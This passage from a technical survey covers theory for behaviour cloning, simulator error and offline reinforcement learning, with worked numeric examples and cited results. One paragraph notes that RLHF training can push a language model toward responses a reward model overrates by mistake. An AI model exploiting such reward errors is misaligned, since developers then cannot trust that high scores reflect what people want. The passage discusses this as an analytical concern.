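One recorded action is enough to reveal what a deterministic expert does in that state. When the expert acts at random, one action reveals much less, and a learner that copies the recorded frequencies will almost never match the expert's probabilities exactly. How much these errors reduce the learner's performance depends on whether we average over many data sets or look at one training run.

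### Copying a coin

Suppose there is one state and one step, and the expert flips a fair coin. The learner sees 100 flips and copies the frequency, so if 54 are heads, it plays heads 54% of the time. The copied frequency is off by 0.04 on average. With two actions, this error equals the TV, so for rewards between 0 and 1 the TV bound allows an average gap of up to 0.04.

The true average gap is zero. If heads earns 1 and tails earns 0, a learner that saw 54 heads earns 0.04 more than the expert, and a learner that saw 46 earns 0.04 less. The two data sets are equally likely, so the errors cancel. This holds for any reward and any bias of the coin, because the learner's frequency of heads matches the expert's on average. TV does not reflect this cancellation because it takes the absolute value of each error before we average.

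The TV grows with the number of actions. With 100 equally likely actions, it takes about 10,000 demonstrations to bring the average TV down to 0.04, while the average performance gap is zero for any number of demonstrations.

### Paying only for missing states

Rajaraman and colleagues extend this cancellation to whole episodes, with rewards of up to 1 per step. Their learner copies the recorded action frequencies for each state and step, and picks an action uniformly at random where it has no data. This method is log-loss cloning with a separate policy for each step.

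The usual route bounds the value gap by H² times the average per-step TV. That TV shrinks only as √(|A|/N), where |A| is the number of actions and N the number of demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues instead prove that the gap, averaged over data sets, is at most of order

|S|H² ln N / N,

where |S| is the number of states. The proof has five steps.

1. Draw the expert's random choices in advance. For each state and step, write down an endless list of actions drawn from the expert's distribution. Whenever a demonstration reaches that state at that step, the expert takes the next unused action on the list. The demonstrations have the same distribution as if the expert had chosen on the spot.
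2. Replace the learner with a simpler one. Wherever there are data, this substitute always takes the first action on the list, and elsewhere it picks uniformly. The real learner picks one of the recorded actions at random. Demonstrations that pass through the same state at the same step are interchangeable, so both learners have the same average return.
3. Add an oracle that takes the first action on every list, including the lists that no demonstration used. An episode needs at most one action from each list, so, averaged over the lists, the oracle behaves exactly like the expert.
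4. Compare the substitute with the oracle. They act identically until the episode reaches a state that is missing from the data at that step. The average gap is therefore at most H times the probability that the oracle reaches such a state.
5. Bound that probability by |S|H ln N / N. If the expert often reaches a state at some step, the data almost certainly include it, so the missing states are mostly ones that the expert rarely reaches.

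The coupling bound does not depend on the number of actions, because its proof never measures how accurately the learner has copied the expert's action distribution. With 50 equally common states, 100 steps and an expert who chooses uniformly among the actions, it guarantees an average loss of at most 5 after about 1.4 million demonstrations. For the same guarantee, the TV bound needs about 95 million demonstrations with 4 actions and 32 billion with 1,000. The lower bound of order |S|H²/N for deterministic experts also applies when experts may act at random, so no learner can improve on the coupling rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

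The coupling result is still a TV bound, but we average the learner's trajectory distribution over all data sets before measuring its distance from the expert's. The errors therefore cancel before we take the absolute values in TV.

### The gap in a single run

A developer who trains one policy on one data set can't rely on this cancellation. In the coin example, about 18% of data sets contain 45 heads or fewer, and a learner trained on one of those loses at least 0.05.

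Foster and colleagues bound the loss in a single run, and their bound depends on how much the expert's own choices affect the return. Let σ² be the average squared advantage of the expert's actions, added up over the steps of an episode. It leaves out luck in the environment, so it is at most the variance of the expert's return. For any two policies,

value gap ≤ √(6σ² × Hel²) + a term of order R × Hel²,

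up to a logarithmic factor in the last term, where Hel² again compares the trajectory distributions. The earlier bound for log-loss cloning, Hel² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, also holds for random experts, so the first term shrinks as 1/√n and the second as 1/n.

The table shows the first term for three experts when H = R = 100, log(|Π|/δ) = 10 and n = 10,000. The generic bound, R × Hel, is 4.5 in every row.

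| Expert's random choices | σ² | First term |
|---|---|---|
| Between equally good actions | 0 | 0 |
| 100 coin flips, each worth 1 | 25 | 0.55 |
| One coin flip that decides the reward at every step | 2,500 | 5.5 |

The second term is the same in every row, roughly 1 times a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. An optimal expert belongs in the top row because it never chooses at random between actions of unequal value. The slow 1/√n rate therefore matters only if the expert sometimes acts suboptimally under the hidden reward.

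The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, which writes the gap as minus the average total of the expert's advantages along the learner's trajectories. Along the expert's own trajectories, that total has mean 0 and variance σ². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far the average of any function g can move between two distributions:

|E_P[g] − E_Q[g]| ≤ √(2(E_P[g²] + E_Q[g²]) × Hel²).

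(The paper prints ½ in place of the first 2, but that version fails if g is always 1 under P and always −1 under Q.) The mean square of the total is σ² under the expert and at most 2σ², plus a small correction, under the learner, which gives the 6σ². Most of the proof goes into keeping that correction small. The total could be as large as H times the largest single advantage, but under the expert it rarely exceeds a few multiples of R, and the proof stops adding terms once it does.

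No method can avoid the 1/√n rate in general. Suppose a single choice between heads and tails decides whether all 100 steps give a reward, and the expert chooses heads either 47.5% or 52.5% of the time. These two cases are hard to tell apart after 100 demonstrations. The learner also doesn't know whether the reward favours heads or tails, so whatever it does, some combination of expert and reward makes it lose at least 2.5 relative to the expert with probability of about 31% or more. More generally, Foster and colleagues prove that for any σ² between H and H², there is a problem with three states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner, even one that can query the expert, loses at least a constant times √(σ²/n) with probability at least 1/8.

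If σ² is as large as H², the number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss below a fixed amount grows as H², even if the learner uses one policy for all steps. With a deterministic expert, the number grows only linearly in H. The growth is also linear if no single action changes the expected return by more than a fixed amount, because σ² then grows only in proportion to H.

The two results are compatible because Rajaraman and colleagues bound the average over data sets, where lucky runs offset unlucky ones, while Foster and colleagues bound the loss possible in a single run. The average result also requires the learner to have a separate, unbiased estimate for every state. Foster and colleagues doubt that this result extends to general policy sets. A neural network has no such unbiased estimates because it uses data from one state to choose actions in another.

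### When no available policy matches the expert

All of these results assume that the learner could match the expert given enough data, but language models often can't. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can easily produce such text by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a model that writes from left to right has to factor the number, which is probably infeasible if the number is large enough.

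Cloning can then pick a much worse model than the best one available. Suppose every prompt has one correct response of 1,000 tokens, and one prompt in 1,000 is in a rare language. Model A always answers ordinary prompts correctly, but in the rare language it gives each correct token a probability of 1%. Model B always answers correctly in the rare language, but on ordinary prompts it gives each correct token a probability of 99.55%.

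| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response right, all prompts | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| TV from the expert | 0.001 | 0.988 |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the expert | 0.002 | 1.79 |
| KL(expert‖model) | 4.61 | 4.51 |

With unlimited data, log-loss training picks model B because it has the lower KL. Model A has a loss of 4.6 on each of the 1,000 tokens in a rare-language response, so these prompts outweigh all the others even though they make up only one in 1,000. Model B's squared Hellinger distance is about 900 times model A's.

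Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that this is close to the worst case. Let W be the largest ratio between the expert's probability for a token and any available model's. With enough data, log-loss training reaches a squared Hellinger distance of at most a constant times

(H log W / δ) × the best available squared Hellinger distance,

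with probability at least 1 − δ. If some model gives zero probability to a token that the expert sometimes produces, W is infinite and there is no guarantee at all. Foster and colleagues avoid the factor of H, but only by assuming that the best available policy is close to the expert in chi-squared divergence, which is astronomically large for model A.

The 1/δ comes from unlucky data sets. Suppose the rare language appears in only one prompt in 10,000. Model A now has the lower KL, so training would pick it with unlimited data. But about 5% of data sets with 500 examples contain a rare-language prompt. A single such prompt adds about 4,600 to model A's total loss, while model B's total loss on all the other prompts is about 2,300, so training picks model B in those cases.

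### Can better training remove the factor of H?

Rohatgi and colleagues remove two of the three factors with little downside. To remove 1/δ, they split the data into parts, train a candidate model on each of several, and use the rest to choose among the candidates with a more robust test. A 1% failure rate requires about ten parts. To remove the dependence on W, they mix a little of the expert's own probability into the model's before computing the loss, which limits the loss from any one token. This requires the expert's token probabilities, which a developer has when training a small model to copy a larger one but not when training on text from the internet. A factor of about H remains, up to logarithms.

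The robust test is the ρ-estimator from statistics. It compares two models by the ratio of the probabilities they give to a whole response and converts that ratio into a score between −1 and 1. In the example above, each ordinary response counts 0.81 in favour of model A, and each rare-language response counts at most 1 in favour of model B, so the test strongly favours model A. When the ρ-estimator chooses from the full set of models, the squared Hellinger distance of its choice is within a constant factor of the smallest in the set, whatever the horizon. But it has to find the model that does best against its strongest rival, using products of thousands of ratios. This search is impractical for large models, though choosing among ten trained candidates takes little compute.

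No loss that adds up over tokens can do as well in the worst case. Rohatgi and colleagues consider any method that chooses its policy one step at a time, using the expert's policy up to that step and its own earlier choices. When each step has its own policy, such a method must lose a factor of order H for some expert, even with unlimited data. In their construction, the best available squared Hellinger distance is 2^(−H), and H times that is about 10^(−28) for 100 tokens. The theorem therefore shows that no better ratio is possible in general, but not that every token-by-token method must fail noticeably.

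Other efficient methods can't do much better, if a standard assumption in cryptography holds. The assumption is about a problem called learning parity with noise. The solver gets strings of bits, each labeled by whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, and must find the subset even though some labels are wrong. Simple algebra would work if every label were correct, but cryptographers believe that the errors make the problem computationally infeasible, and they build encryption schemes on that belief.

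Rohatgi and colleagues hide this puzzle in a sequence of tokens. Each token is almost a fair coin flip and reveals very little about the answer, but the information adds up over the sequence. A learner that came close to the best available model would have to pick up the hidden pattern, which would solve the puzzle. So no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than every power of H. The result covers even simple models that choose each token from a weighted sum of fixed features. It doesn't rule out a factor such as √H, and it doesn't apply if the learner sees the expert's probabilities.

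For these simple models with a vocabulary of two tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues reduce the factor from H to H/K by learning blocks of K tokens at a time. The running time is polynomial for any fixed K but grows very quickly with K.

For language models, these results suggest that more text and longer training won't always make up for what a model can't represent. A larger or better-suited model reduces the smallest distance it can achieve, which is the term H multiplies. But the theorems describe worst cases and don't measure how large the factor is for real text.

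### Other ways to judge an imperfect model

*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) points out that the dependence on the horizon comes partly from measuring error in squared Hellinger distance, which log-loss training doesn't minimise. With unlimited data, log-loss training picks the available model with the lowest KL by definition, so the factor is 1 when error is measured in KL. Model B has the lower KL. But a KL of 4.51 only guarantees, through the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, that the TV is at most 0.994, so the better factor gives no useful bound on reward.

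KL makes more sense as a measure when the user can try many times. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that writes N responses, from which a checker picks the best. It measures how often the training distribution produces a response that the model makes at least N times less likely than the training distribution does. Model B makes the right ordinary response only about 91 times less likely than the expert does. With 1,000 attempts per prompt, model B, which log-loss training picked, finds the right response 99.998% of the time, while model A stays at 99.9% because it never answers in the rare language.

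Chen and colleagues prove that cloning can have good coverage even when its KL is large or infinite. If an event with probability 0.001 never appears in the data, a model that copies frequencies gives it probability 0, which makes the KL infinite, but coverage fails only on that event. In a graph reasoning task, the final KL grew in proportion to response length while the coverage measure didn't, and coverage predicted success better than KL did when N was large.

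Their main theorem assumes that the learner can match the training distribution. Without that assumption, coverage may depend on the smallest KL divergence from the training distribution that any available model achieves. They prove a better result for convex sets of models, which include every mixture of their members. For these sets, cloning's coverage depends only on the best coverage that any model in the set achieves. They also give a tournament method for choosing among any set of models. A language model that represents its training text imperfectly can therefore still be a good starting point for reinforcement learning or repeated sampling, if there is a way to recognise good responses.

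Cao and Vempala limit the complexity of the test instead of the number of attempts. Their test takes a passage from a real document and the next k tokens, which come from either the document or the model, and a network of limited size must be able to compute it. They prove that training a recurrent network of suitable size on next-token loss alone produces a model that no such test can distinguish from the training text by more than a chosen margin ε. The required network size grows polynomially with k and doesn't depend on document length, but the bound on computing time is exponential in k.

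The argument still holds when the model cannot match the training distribution. If some test could tell the model's text from real text, making the continuations that the test flags less likely would lower the loss by at least ε²/(4k) per token. A slightly larger network could make this correction itself. So if training a slightly larger network lowers the loss by less than ε²/(4k) per token, no such test exists.

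Each window starts from real text, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors that accumulate in the model's own writing. Model B makes a mistake in about 4% of 10-token windows that begin after correct text, but in 99% of complete ordinary responses. The theorem helps explain why models write locally coherent text, but it bounds the reward only if the reward depends on a short continuation of human writing.

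### Finding out which mistakes are costly

If a learner can't avoid mistakes, the policy closest to the expert's may not earn the most reward. Suppose an expert crosses a narrow bridge in 20 steps and earns 1. The learner slips with probability 5% at each step, so it gets across 36% of the time. It could instead take a detour that always earns 0.9. Its TV from the expert is 0.64 on the bridge and 1 on the detour, so minimising TV leads to the worse policy. Cloning can't discover the detour, because the expert never takes it.

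Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, argue that a learner in this position has to interact with the environment to find out which mistakes greatly reduce its reward. Their method alternates between picking a reward, from a given class, that favours the expert over the learner's policies so far and improving the learner on that reward. If the class contains only rewards for arriving, the detour scores well. If it contains every bounded reward, the method is again comparing the learner with the expert in TV.

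To save computation, earlier versions of the method start the learner's practice from states in the demonstrations. This works poorly if the learner can't reach those states or can't continue from them. A humanoid robot may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without ever being able to get there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that practice from the expert's states avoids quadratic growth in the loss if, roughly, the available policies can come close to the best improvement at those states for any reward in the class. They also prove that it helps to add starting states that the best available policy would visit, such as those in recordings of less skilled robots. In their control and locomotion experiments, adding these states worked better than using the expert's alone when the learner couldn't match the expert.

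They also show that a learner can, in principle, avoid compounding errors with only recorded demonstrations if it knows how the environment responds. Their tournament method compares policies by the states and actions they visit. The selected policy's value gap is at most 6/(1 − γ) times the smallest TV between the expert's visitation distribution and that of any available policy, plus an error that shrinks with more data. This is six times the TV bound for the best match. The method does not account for the computation required, and its guarantee is vacuous for the robot at the bridge because every available policy is far from the expert.

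Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which matching the expert is possible but wasteful. The expert chooses its first action by a complicated random rule, and a simple second action can correct any first one. A learner that only has recorded demonstrations must learn the complicated rule, which can take arbitrarily many demonstrations. DAgger needs only a few episodes to learn the correction, and its value gap is then zero even though its first action is still nothing like the expert's.

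A language model can practise in the same way, because its environment only appends the token it chooses. Reinforcement learning on its own responses can reward it for saying a number is too large to factor, or for using a calculator, even if the training text always gives the factors. By analogy with the backflip, it may help to start practice from partial responses the model could have written itself, as well as from human ones. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether interactive methods outside their token-by-token class can avoid the factor of H.

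## What follows when the simulator or the training data differ from the real setting?

In most of the comparisons so far, two policies acted in the same environment, so the environment's probabilities cancelled. When a developer trains or tests a policy in a simulator and then runs it in the real world, the policy is the same in both settings but the transition probabilities differ, so they no longer cancel.

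Suppose a simulator gives the delivery robot a 20% chance of rain at each yard crossing, while the true chance is 30%. The simulated and true distributions over what happens next are 0.1 apart in TV at each crossing and identical in the corridor. A robot that crosses the yard at both junctions delivers a dry parcel 64% of the time in the simulator and 49% of the time in reality, while a robot that keeps to the corridor does equally well in both. The error can also lead a developer to choose the worse route. If the corridor is slow and a parcel sent that way earns 0.6 instead of 1, the yard looks better in the simulator (0.64 against 0.6) but earns only 0.49 on average in reality.

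### The simulation lemma

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the simulation lemma in 2002 to analyse how a learner should explore. It compares the value of one policy in two environments. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and the TV between the two environments' next-state distributions is at most ε for every state and action, then for any policy

value gap ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

The usual proof is recursive. Let D be the largest difference, over all starting states, between the policy's discounted return in the real environment and in the simulator. Starting from any one state, the difference has two sources:

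- The next state follows a different distribution. Returns from the next state have a range of at most 1/(1 − γ), so by the TV bound this contributes at most γε/(1 − γ).
- Even from the same next state, the two returns can differ by up to D, which contributes at most γD.

So D ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma. If the simulator's rewards are also wrong by up to ρ at each step, the bound rises by ρ/(1 − γ). The lemma has the same form as the earlier bound for two policies in one environment, except for an extra factor of γ, which appears because a wrong transition can affect rewards only from the second step onwards.

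### The tight version

The recursion allows the simulator to misplace a fresh ε of probability at every step. After enough steps the total exceeds 1, which no pair of distributions can do. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, avoid this by tracking the overlap between the two state distributions. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap, so after t steps at least (1 − ε)^t remains, as in the coupling bound for policies. Only the probability outside the overlap can produce a difference in reward. Adding up its discounted share gives

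value gap ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) = γε/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)).

This bound matches the original lemma except that one factor of 1 − γ in the denominator becomes 1 − γ + γε. The two bounds agree for small ε, and the original is the best possible bound that is linear in ε. The table compares them at γ = 0.99, where the largest possible value is 100. Lobel and Parr state the transition error as an L1 distance, which is twice the TV.

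| L1 transition error | TV (ε) | Original lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

Two states are enough to attain the tight bound. In the real environment, the agent always stays in its current state, earning 1 per step in the first state and 0 in the second. The simulator is the same except that the agent moves from the first state to the second with probability ε at each step. The first state's value is 1/(1 − γ) in the real environment and 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) in the simulator, so the simulator's error acts like a reduction in the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − ε). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the factor falls to 0.9801, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

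Without discounting, for H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the recursive bound is 49.5 and the tight bound is 36.6. Both are slightly lower than the corresponding bounds for two policies.

### Which transition errors change the value?

"Tight" here means that no smaller bound holds for every pair of environments with the same ε. For a particular pair, unrolling the recursion without taking absolute values gives an exact formula, which plays the role that the performance difference lemma plays for policies. When the rewards are the same in both environments,

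real value − simulated value = γ/(1 − γ) × the average of (E_real[V̂(s′)] − E_sim[V̂(s′)]).

Here V̂ is the policy's value in the simulator, s′ is the next state, and the average is over the states and actions that the policy visits in the real environment. An error has no effect if the policy never visits the states and actions where it occurs, or if it only replaces one next state with another of equal value.

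*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) uses a television showing static in the background as its example of a harmless error. The total variation distance between the real environment and a simulator that leaves out the static can be close to 1 at every step, yet every policy that ignores the screen has the same value in both.

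The same distinction affects how much data a simulator needs. Suppose a state has 1,000 equally likely successors, and a developer estimates their probabilities from 1,000 recorded transitions. The TV distance between the estimated and true distributions is about 0.37, mainly because more than a third of the successors never appear in the records. The average value of the next state is much easier to estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the gap between a sample average and the true average, shows that the error is at most about 5% of the range of the values, with 99% probability. This holds if the value function doesn't depend on those 1,000 records. Jamieson's lecture slides *Offline Reinforcement Learning* meet that condition by using separate data for each step and working backwards from the last one.

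### Choosing a policy inside the simulator

A developer usually uses a simulator to find a good policy, which is harder than evaluating a given one. Let π* be the best policy in reality and π̂ the best policy in the simulator. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π* in the simulator, the real loss from using π̂ is at most the amount by which the simulator undervalues π* plus the amount by which it overvalues π̂. Lobel and Parr use this to show that the loss is at most twice the simulation bound.

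Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, replace the worst-case error with averages. In their bound the loss is at most

2γ/(1 − γ)² × (average TV error where π* goes + average TV error where π̂ goes),

with both averages taken over the states and actions that the policies visit in the learned simulator. Using the range of the value function, as in the recursive proof, removes the leading 2.

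The simulator's error in the states π̂ visits is more dangerous, because policy search favours actions that the simulator overvalues. In the robot example, the simulator is exactly right about the corridor, and the whole loss arises because it overvalues the yard.

Rigter and colleagues want a simulator for tasks that haven't been specified yet, so they can't know which states either policy will visit. They bound both average errors by the error under a policy chosen to maximize it, and they collect more data from the versions of the environment where the estimated error is largest. In simulated control tasks, policies trained in the resulting simulator were more robust than those from several baselines and did better in environments outside the training range.

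### Model error plus policy shift

A learned simulator is most accurate where its training data came from, which is usually an older policy. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, combine this error with the change in policy. Let ε_m be the model's average TV error on the old policy's states, taking the step where this average is largest, and let ε_π be the largest per-step TV between the old and new policies. With rewards between 0 and 1, their bound becomes

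real value ≥ value in the model − γ(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² − 2ε_π/(1 − γ).

The policy shift counts twice because the proof uses the old policy in the real environment as an intermediate step, since the model's error is measured only on data from there. The proof compares the new policy with the old one in the real environment, then compares the old policy in the real environment with the new one in the model. With γ = 0.99 and the model error and policy shift both at 0.001, the new policy must gain 29.9 out of a possible 100 in the model before the bound guarantees any improvement in the real environment.

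To reduce the dependence on the horizon, Janner and colleagues start each simulated run from a real recorded state and continue it for only k steps. In their bound, with rewards again between 0 and 1, adding one more step to a run of length k removes γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) from the penalty and adds (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ). The amount added is always larger, so the penalty is smallest at k = 0, which means never using the model.

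The pessimism comes from the 2ε_π term, which allows the model to be completely wrong wherever the new policy departs from the old one. Janner and colleagues found that model error did rise as the policy moved away from the one that collected the data, but more slowly when the model had more training data. If ε_m′ is the model's error on the new policy's own states, each extra simulated step adds only ε_m′/(1 − γ). After k steps, another one then reduces the penalty as long as ε_m′ is below γ^k ε_π. If the model's error is half the policy shift and γ = 0.99, the best length is 69 steps.

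Model-based policy optimization (MBPO) uses much shorter runs. On a simulated hopping robot, increasing the run length from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, though a constant length of 1 kept much of the benefit. Runs of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained worse policies, and runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million. The policies did not seem to exploit the model's errors, and the model tended to underestimate their real returns.

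Xu and colleagues treat learning a simulator as imitation learning, with the real environment as the expert. The simulator takes a state and an action as input and outputs the next state. Fitting each next state separately is then behaviour cloning, and the model error enters the value gap with a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². Adversarial imitation, with a classifier applied to state, action and next-state triples, lowers the factor to 1/(1 − γ), although, as with policies, the distance it minimises is harder to make small.

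In both cases, the bound has a second term for the shift away from the data-collecting policy, and this term still contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and a KL divergence of only 0.0001 between the policies in every state, the term is 283, although returns can differ by at most 200. It is still 283 for a perfect simulator, whose true value gap is zero, because the theorem measures the simulator's error only in states the data-collecting policy visited.

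Xu and colleagues compared the two ways of training a simulator on three simulated locomotion tasks, with 20 recorded trajectories each. The adversarial simulator predicted the policy's value more accurately on all three. They tested only the policy that had collected the data, so the experiment doesn't show how accurately either simulator would predict the value of a new policy.

### Looking for the errors that a policy could exploit

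Dann and colleagues train the simulator directly for the new policy. They set up a game in which one player searches for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that gap. Searching over all policies takes a lot of computation, so the practical version uses a classifier-like critic to detect any difference between real and simulated transitions.

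This simplification loses part of the original aim, as the paper acknowledges. A critic that penalises every detectable difference also penalises a simulator for getting the television static wrong. To return to a guarantee about policies, Dann and colleagues assume that the data cover them. If no policy of interest visits any state-action pair more than κ times as often as the data do, and the simulator's average TV error on the data is ε̄, then for rewards between 0 and 1

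value gap ≤ κγε̄/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, κ = 10 and ε̄ = 0.0001, this is 9.9.

To improve the coverage, they send a policy into the real environment with the simulator's one-step error as its reward, then retrain the simulator on the data it collects. They prove that the value gap of every policy is at most a constant times the highest total error that any policy can collect. They call this a duality, but the theorem gives only an upper bound. A policy can collect a large error by watching the static without revealing any gap in value.

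In one test, an agent had to pass through a narrow gap with a strong downward wind. Random data rarely covered the gap, but the critic flagged it, and the next rounds of data corrected the simulator there. On five simulated control tasks whose initial data under-represented the difficult regions, the method cut prediction error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. The ordinary simulator used for comparison trained only on the initial data, so some of the improvement may come from better data.

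In a further test, new policies were trained entirely inside each finished simulator, after a million steps of real data collection. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible real return on all four tasks. Those trained in simulators built the ordinary way, on data from a reward-maximising policy, failed on three.

Oversampling the hard cases too strongly made training less reliable. On the simulated hopping robot, the error in the difficult regions was 0.140 with ordinary training, 0.119 with sample weights capped at 10, and 0.077 with weights capped at 3.

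### Predictors and reward models on new data

The same question arises in one-step prediction, when a predictor is trained on one distribution of cases and used on another. An error is an event, so its probability can rise by at most the TV between the two distributions. If the error rate is 2% on the training distribution and the TV is 0.1, the error rate in use can be as high as 12%.

The distributions here must be over pairs of a case and its correct answer. If the same cases arrive in the same proportions but their correct answers have changed, the TV distance between the two distributions of cases is 0, and the error rate can still rise to 100%.

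The error rate reaches 12% only if the whole shift replaces cases the predictor gets right with cases it gets wrong. Suppose 80% of the training cases are printed forms, with an error rate of 1%, and 20% are handwritten, with an error rate of 6%, for an average of 2%. If the proportions in use are 70% and 30%, with no change within each type, the TV distance is 0.1 but the error rate rises only to 2.5%. If the proportions are 90% and 10% instead, the TV distance is again 0.1 and the error rate falls to 1.5%.

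The cases within each type are the same as before, so only each type's error rate matters. These rates have a range of 5 percentage points, so the TV bound is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points, which is exact here. If instead 10% of the cases in use are of a type absent from the training data, and the rest keep their old proportions, the overall error rate is 1.8% plus a tenth of the unknown error rate on the new type, so it can be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%.

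If no case is more than twice as common in use as in training, the error rate is at most 4%, whatever the TV.

Shifts caused by optimisation are more likely to approach the worst case. In RLHF, training moves the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Dann and colleagues point out that this is the simulator problem with the reward model in place of the simulator, and that the usual remedy has the same form. Developers train a policy against the reward model, ask people to judge what it produces, and add the judgements to the training data. Dann and colleagues have not yet tested their own method on language models.

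Some kinds of optimisation limit how much a reward model's average error can grow. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, the reward model is wrong by 0.02 on average over a language model's responses, and a developer uses it to pick the best of five responses. The TV between the chosen responses and ordinary ones is about 0.53 when no two scores tie, so the TV bound limits the average error only to about 0.55. But picking the best of five makes no response more than five times as likely, so the density ratio is at most 5 and the average error is at most 5 × 0.02 = 0.10.

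### Why learning from fixed data needs coverage

Offline reinforcement learning tries to find a good policy from recorded episodes alone. Its theory measures how well the data cover a good policy, usually by κ, the largest ratio of the policy's state-action density to the data's. TV is a poor measure of coverage because it can be small when the data lack a state-action pair that the good policy visits, and large when the data include every such pair.

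Suppose the data come from a policy that picks uniformly among 100 actions, and the best policy always picks one of them. The TV between the two policies is 0.99, but about 1% of the records contain the best action. With a million records, each action appears about 10,000 times. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with 99% probability every action's average is within about 0.022 of its true mean, so the action with the highest recorded average is at most 0.045 worse than the best one. If an episode consists of ten such choices, each on an unrelated question, the trajectory TV is 1 − 10^(−20), while the density ratio for states and actions is still 100.

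Suppose a hospital's records come from doctors who never combine two particular drugs. A new policy agrees with the doctors for 99% of patients and prescribes the combination to the remaining 1%. The TV distance is 0.01, but the density ratio is infinite, and no amount of these records can show whether the combination cures those patients or kills them. The TV bound still holds and limits the change in average survival to one percentage point, which could still mean 100 more deaths among 10,000 patients.

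If the TV between the data and the best policy is small, copying the policy that produced the data loses at most R × TV, even without learning anything about rewards. Coverage is the relevant condition for a learner meant to do better than its data.

Jamieson's slides prove a coverage-dependent bound on the loss of the simplest method, which estimates the transition probabilities from the data and finds the best policy in the resulting simulator. The loss is at most twice the sum, over the steps, of the estimates' uncertainty at the states and actions the best policy visits plus their uncertainty at those the learned policy visits. The uncertainty of a state and action at a given step is H√(ln(8|S||A|H/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of times they appear in the data at that step, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

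The part that depends on the learned policy can be very large. Suppose the records contain 10,000 uses of a standard treatment, with an average reward of 0.8, and one use each of 1,000 experimental treatments, each with a true success rate of 10%. About 100 of the experimental treatments will have succeeded on their only attempt, for a recorded average of 1. The simple method picks one of these and earns 0.1 on average, instead of about 0.8 with the standard treatment.

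Pessimistic value iteration subtracts the uncertainty from each estimate before choosing. In this example, the standard treatment then scores about 0.78 and each experimental one scores below zero, so the method chooses correctly. In general, with high probability, the method does not overestimate the value of the policy it chooses. This removes the overvaluation part of the loss, so the loss is at most twice the uncertainty in the states and actions the best policy visits.

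If the best policy is deterministic, the data contain n episodes, and each state and action appears about as often as expected, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into

loss ≤ H²√(2κ|S| ln(8|S||A|H/δ)/n).

The number of episodes needed for a given loss is proportional to κ. The data don't need to cover bad policies, and the result doesn't involve TV.

### Changes that the data cannot show

Coverage can also fail after deployment. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies a retailer that sets each store's orders with a simulator fitted to past sales. If a store orders ten units and sells out every day, its records are the same whether customers want eleven units or fifty. Refitting the simulator to these records doesn't help, because a model that estimates each action separately keeps its old estimate for any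 order the store never places.

The loss from repeatedly refitting a simulator to the operator's own data can provably grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose the usual action is 0.1 better than an alternative at first, and the alternative improves by 0.01 in every period in which the operator doesn't use it. The two are equal after 10 periods. Over 110 periods, switching after 60 earns 25 more than never switching, and over 210 periods, switching at the best time earns 100 more. An operator who refits the simulator to its own data every period never switches, because those data contain only the usual action, whose outcomes don't change.

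A model with more structure can sometimes predict the result of an untried action. If demand is always low, medium or high, and the profit of every order size at each level is known, the average profits at two different order sizes are usually enough to work out how often each level occurs. The average profit of a larger, untried order can then be calculated from those frequencies.

Otherwise someone has to try the action, and the coupling argument for the two experts gives a lower bound on the expected loss from doing so. Consider two cases, one in which nothing has changed and one in which only the untried action has. The operator's records can differ between them only if the operator tries that action, so the TV distance between the records' distributions is at most the probability of trying it at least once. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate that detects the change 90% of the time therefore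 requires the operator to try the action with probability at least 0.85, even if nothing has changed. If each attempt then loses at least 2 in expected value, the expected loss is at least 1.7. The actual expected loss is usually higher, because one noisy outcome is rarely enough to detect the change reliably.

Parikh and colleagues compared strategies in a simulated fleet of vending machines. When stocking mistakes cost little, no strategy beat the original simulator's policy by more than a few percent. When mistakes were expensive and a hidden shift in demand affected only a few machines, refitting a structured model to the ordinary sales data did best. When the shift affected many machines, randomised trials on a sample of machines did best in most scenarios, but exploring on every machine did best when the shift was slowest.

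## Why can the bound be useless for two policies that behave almost alike?

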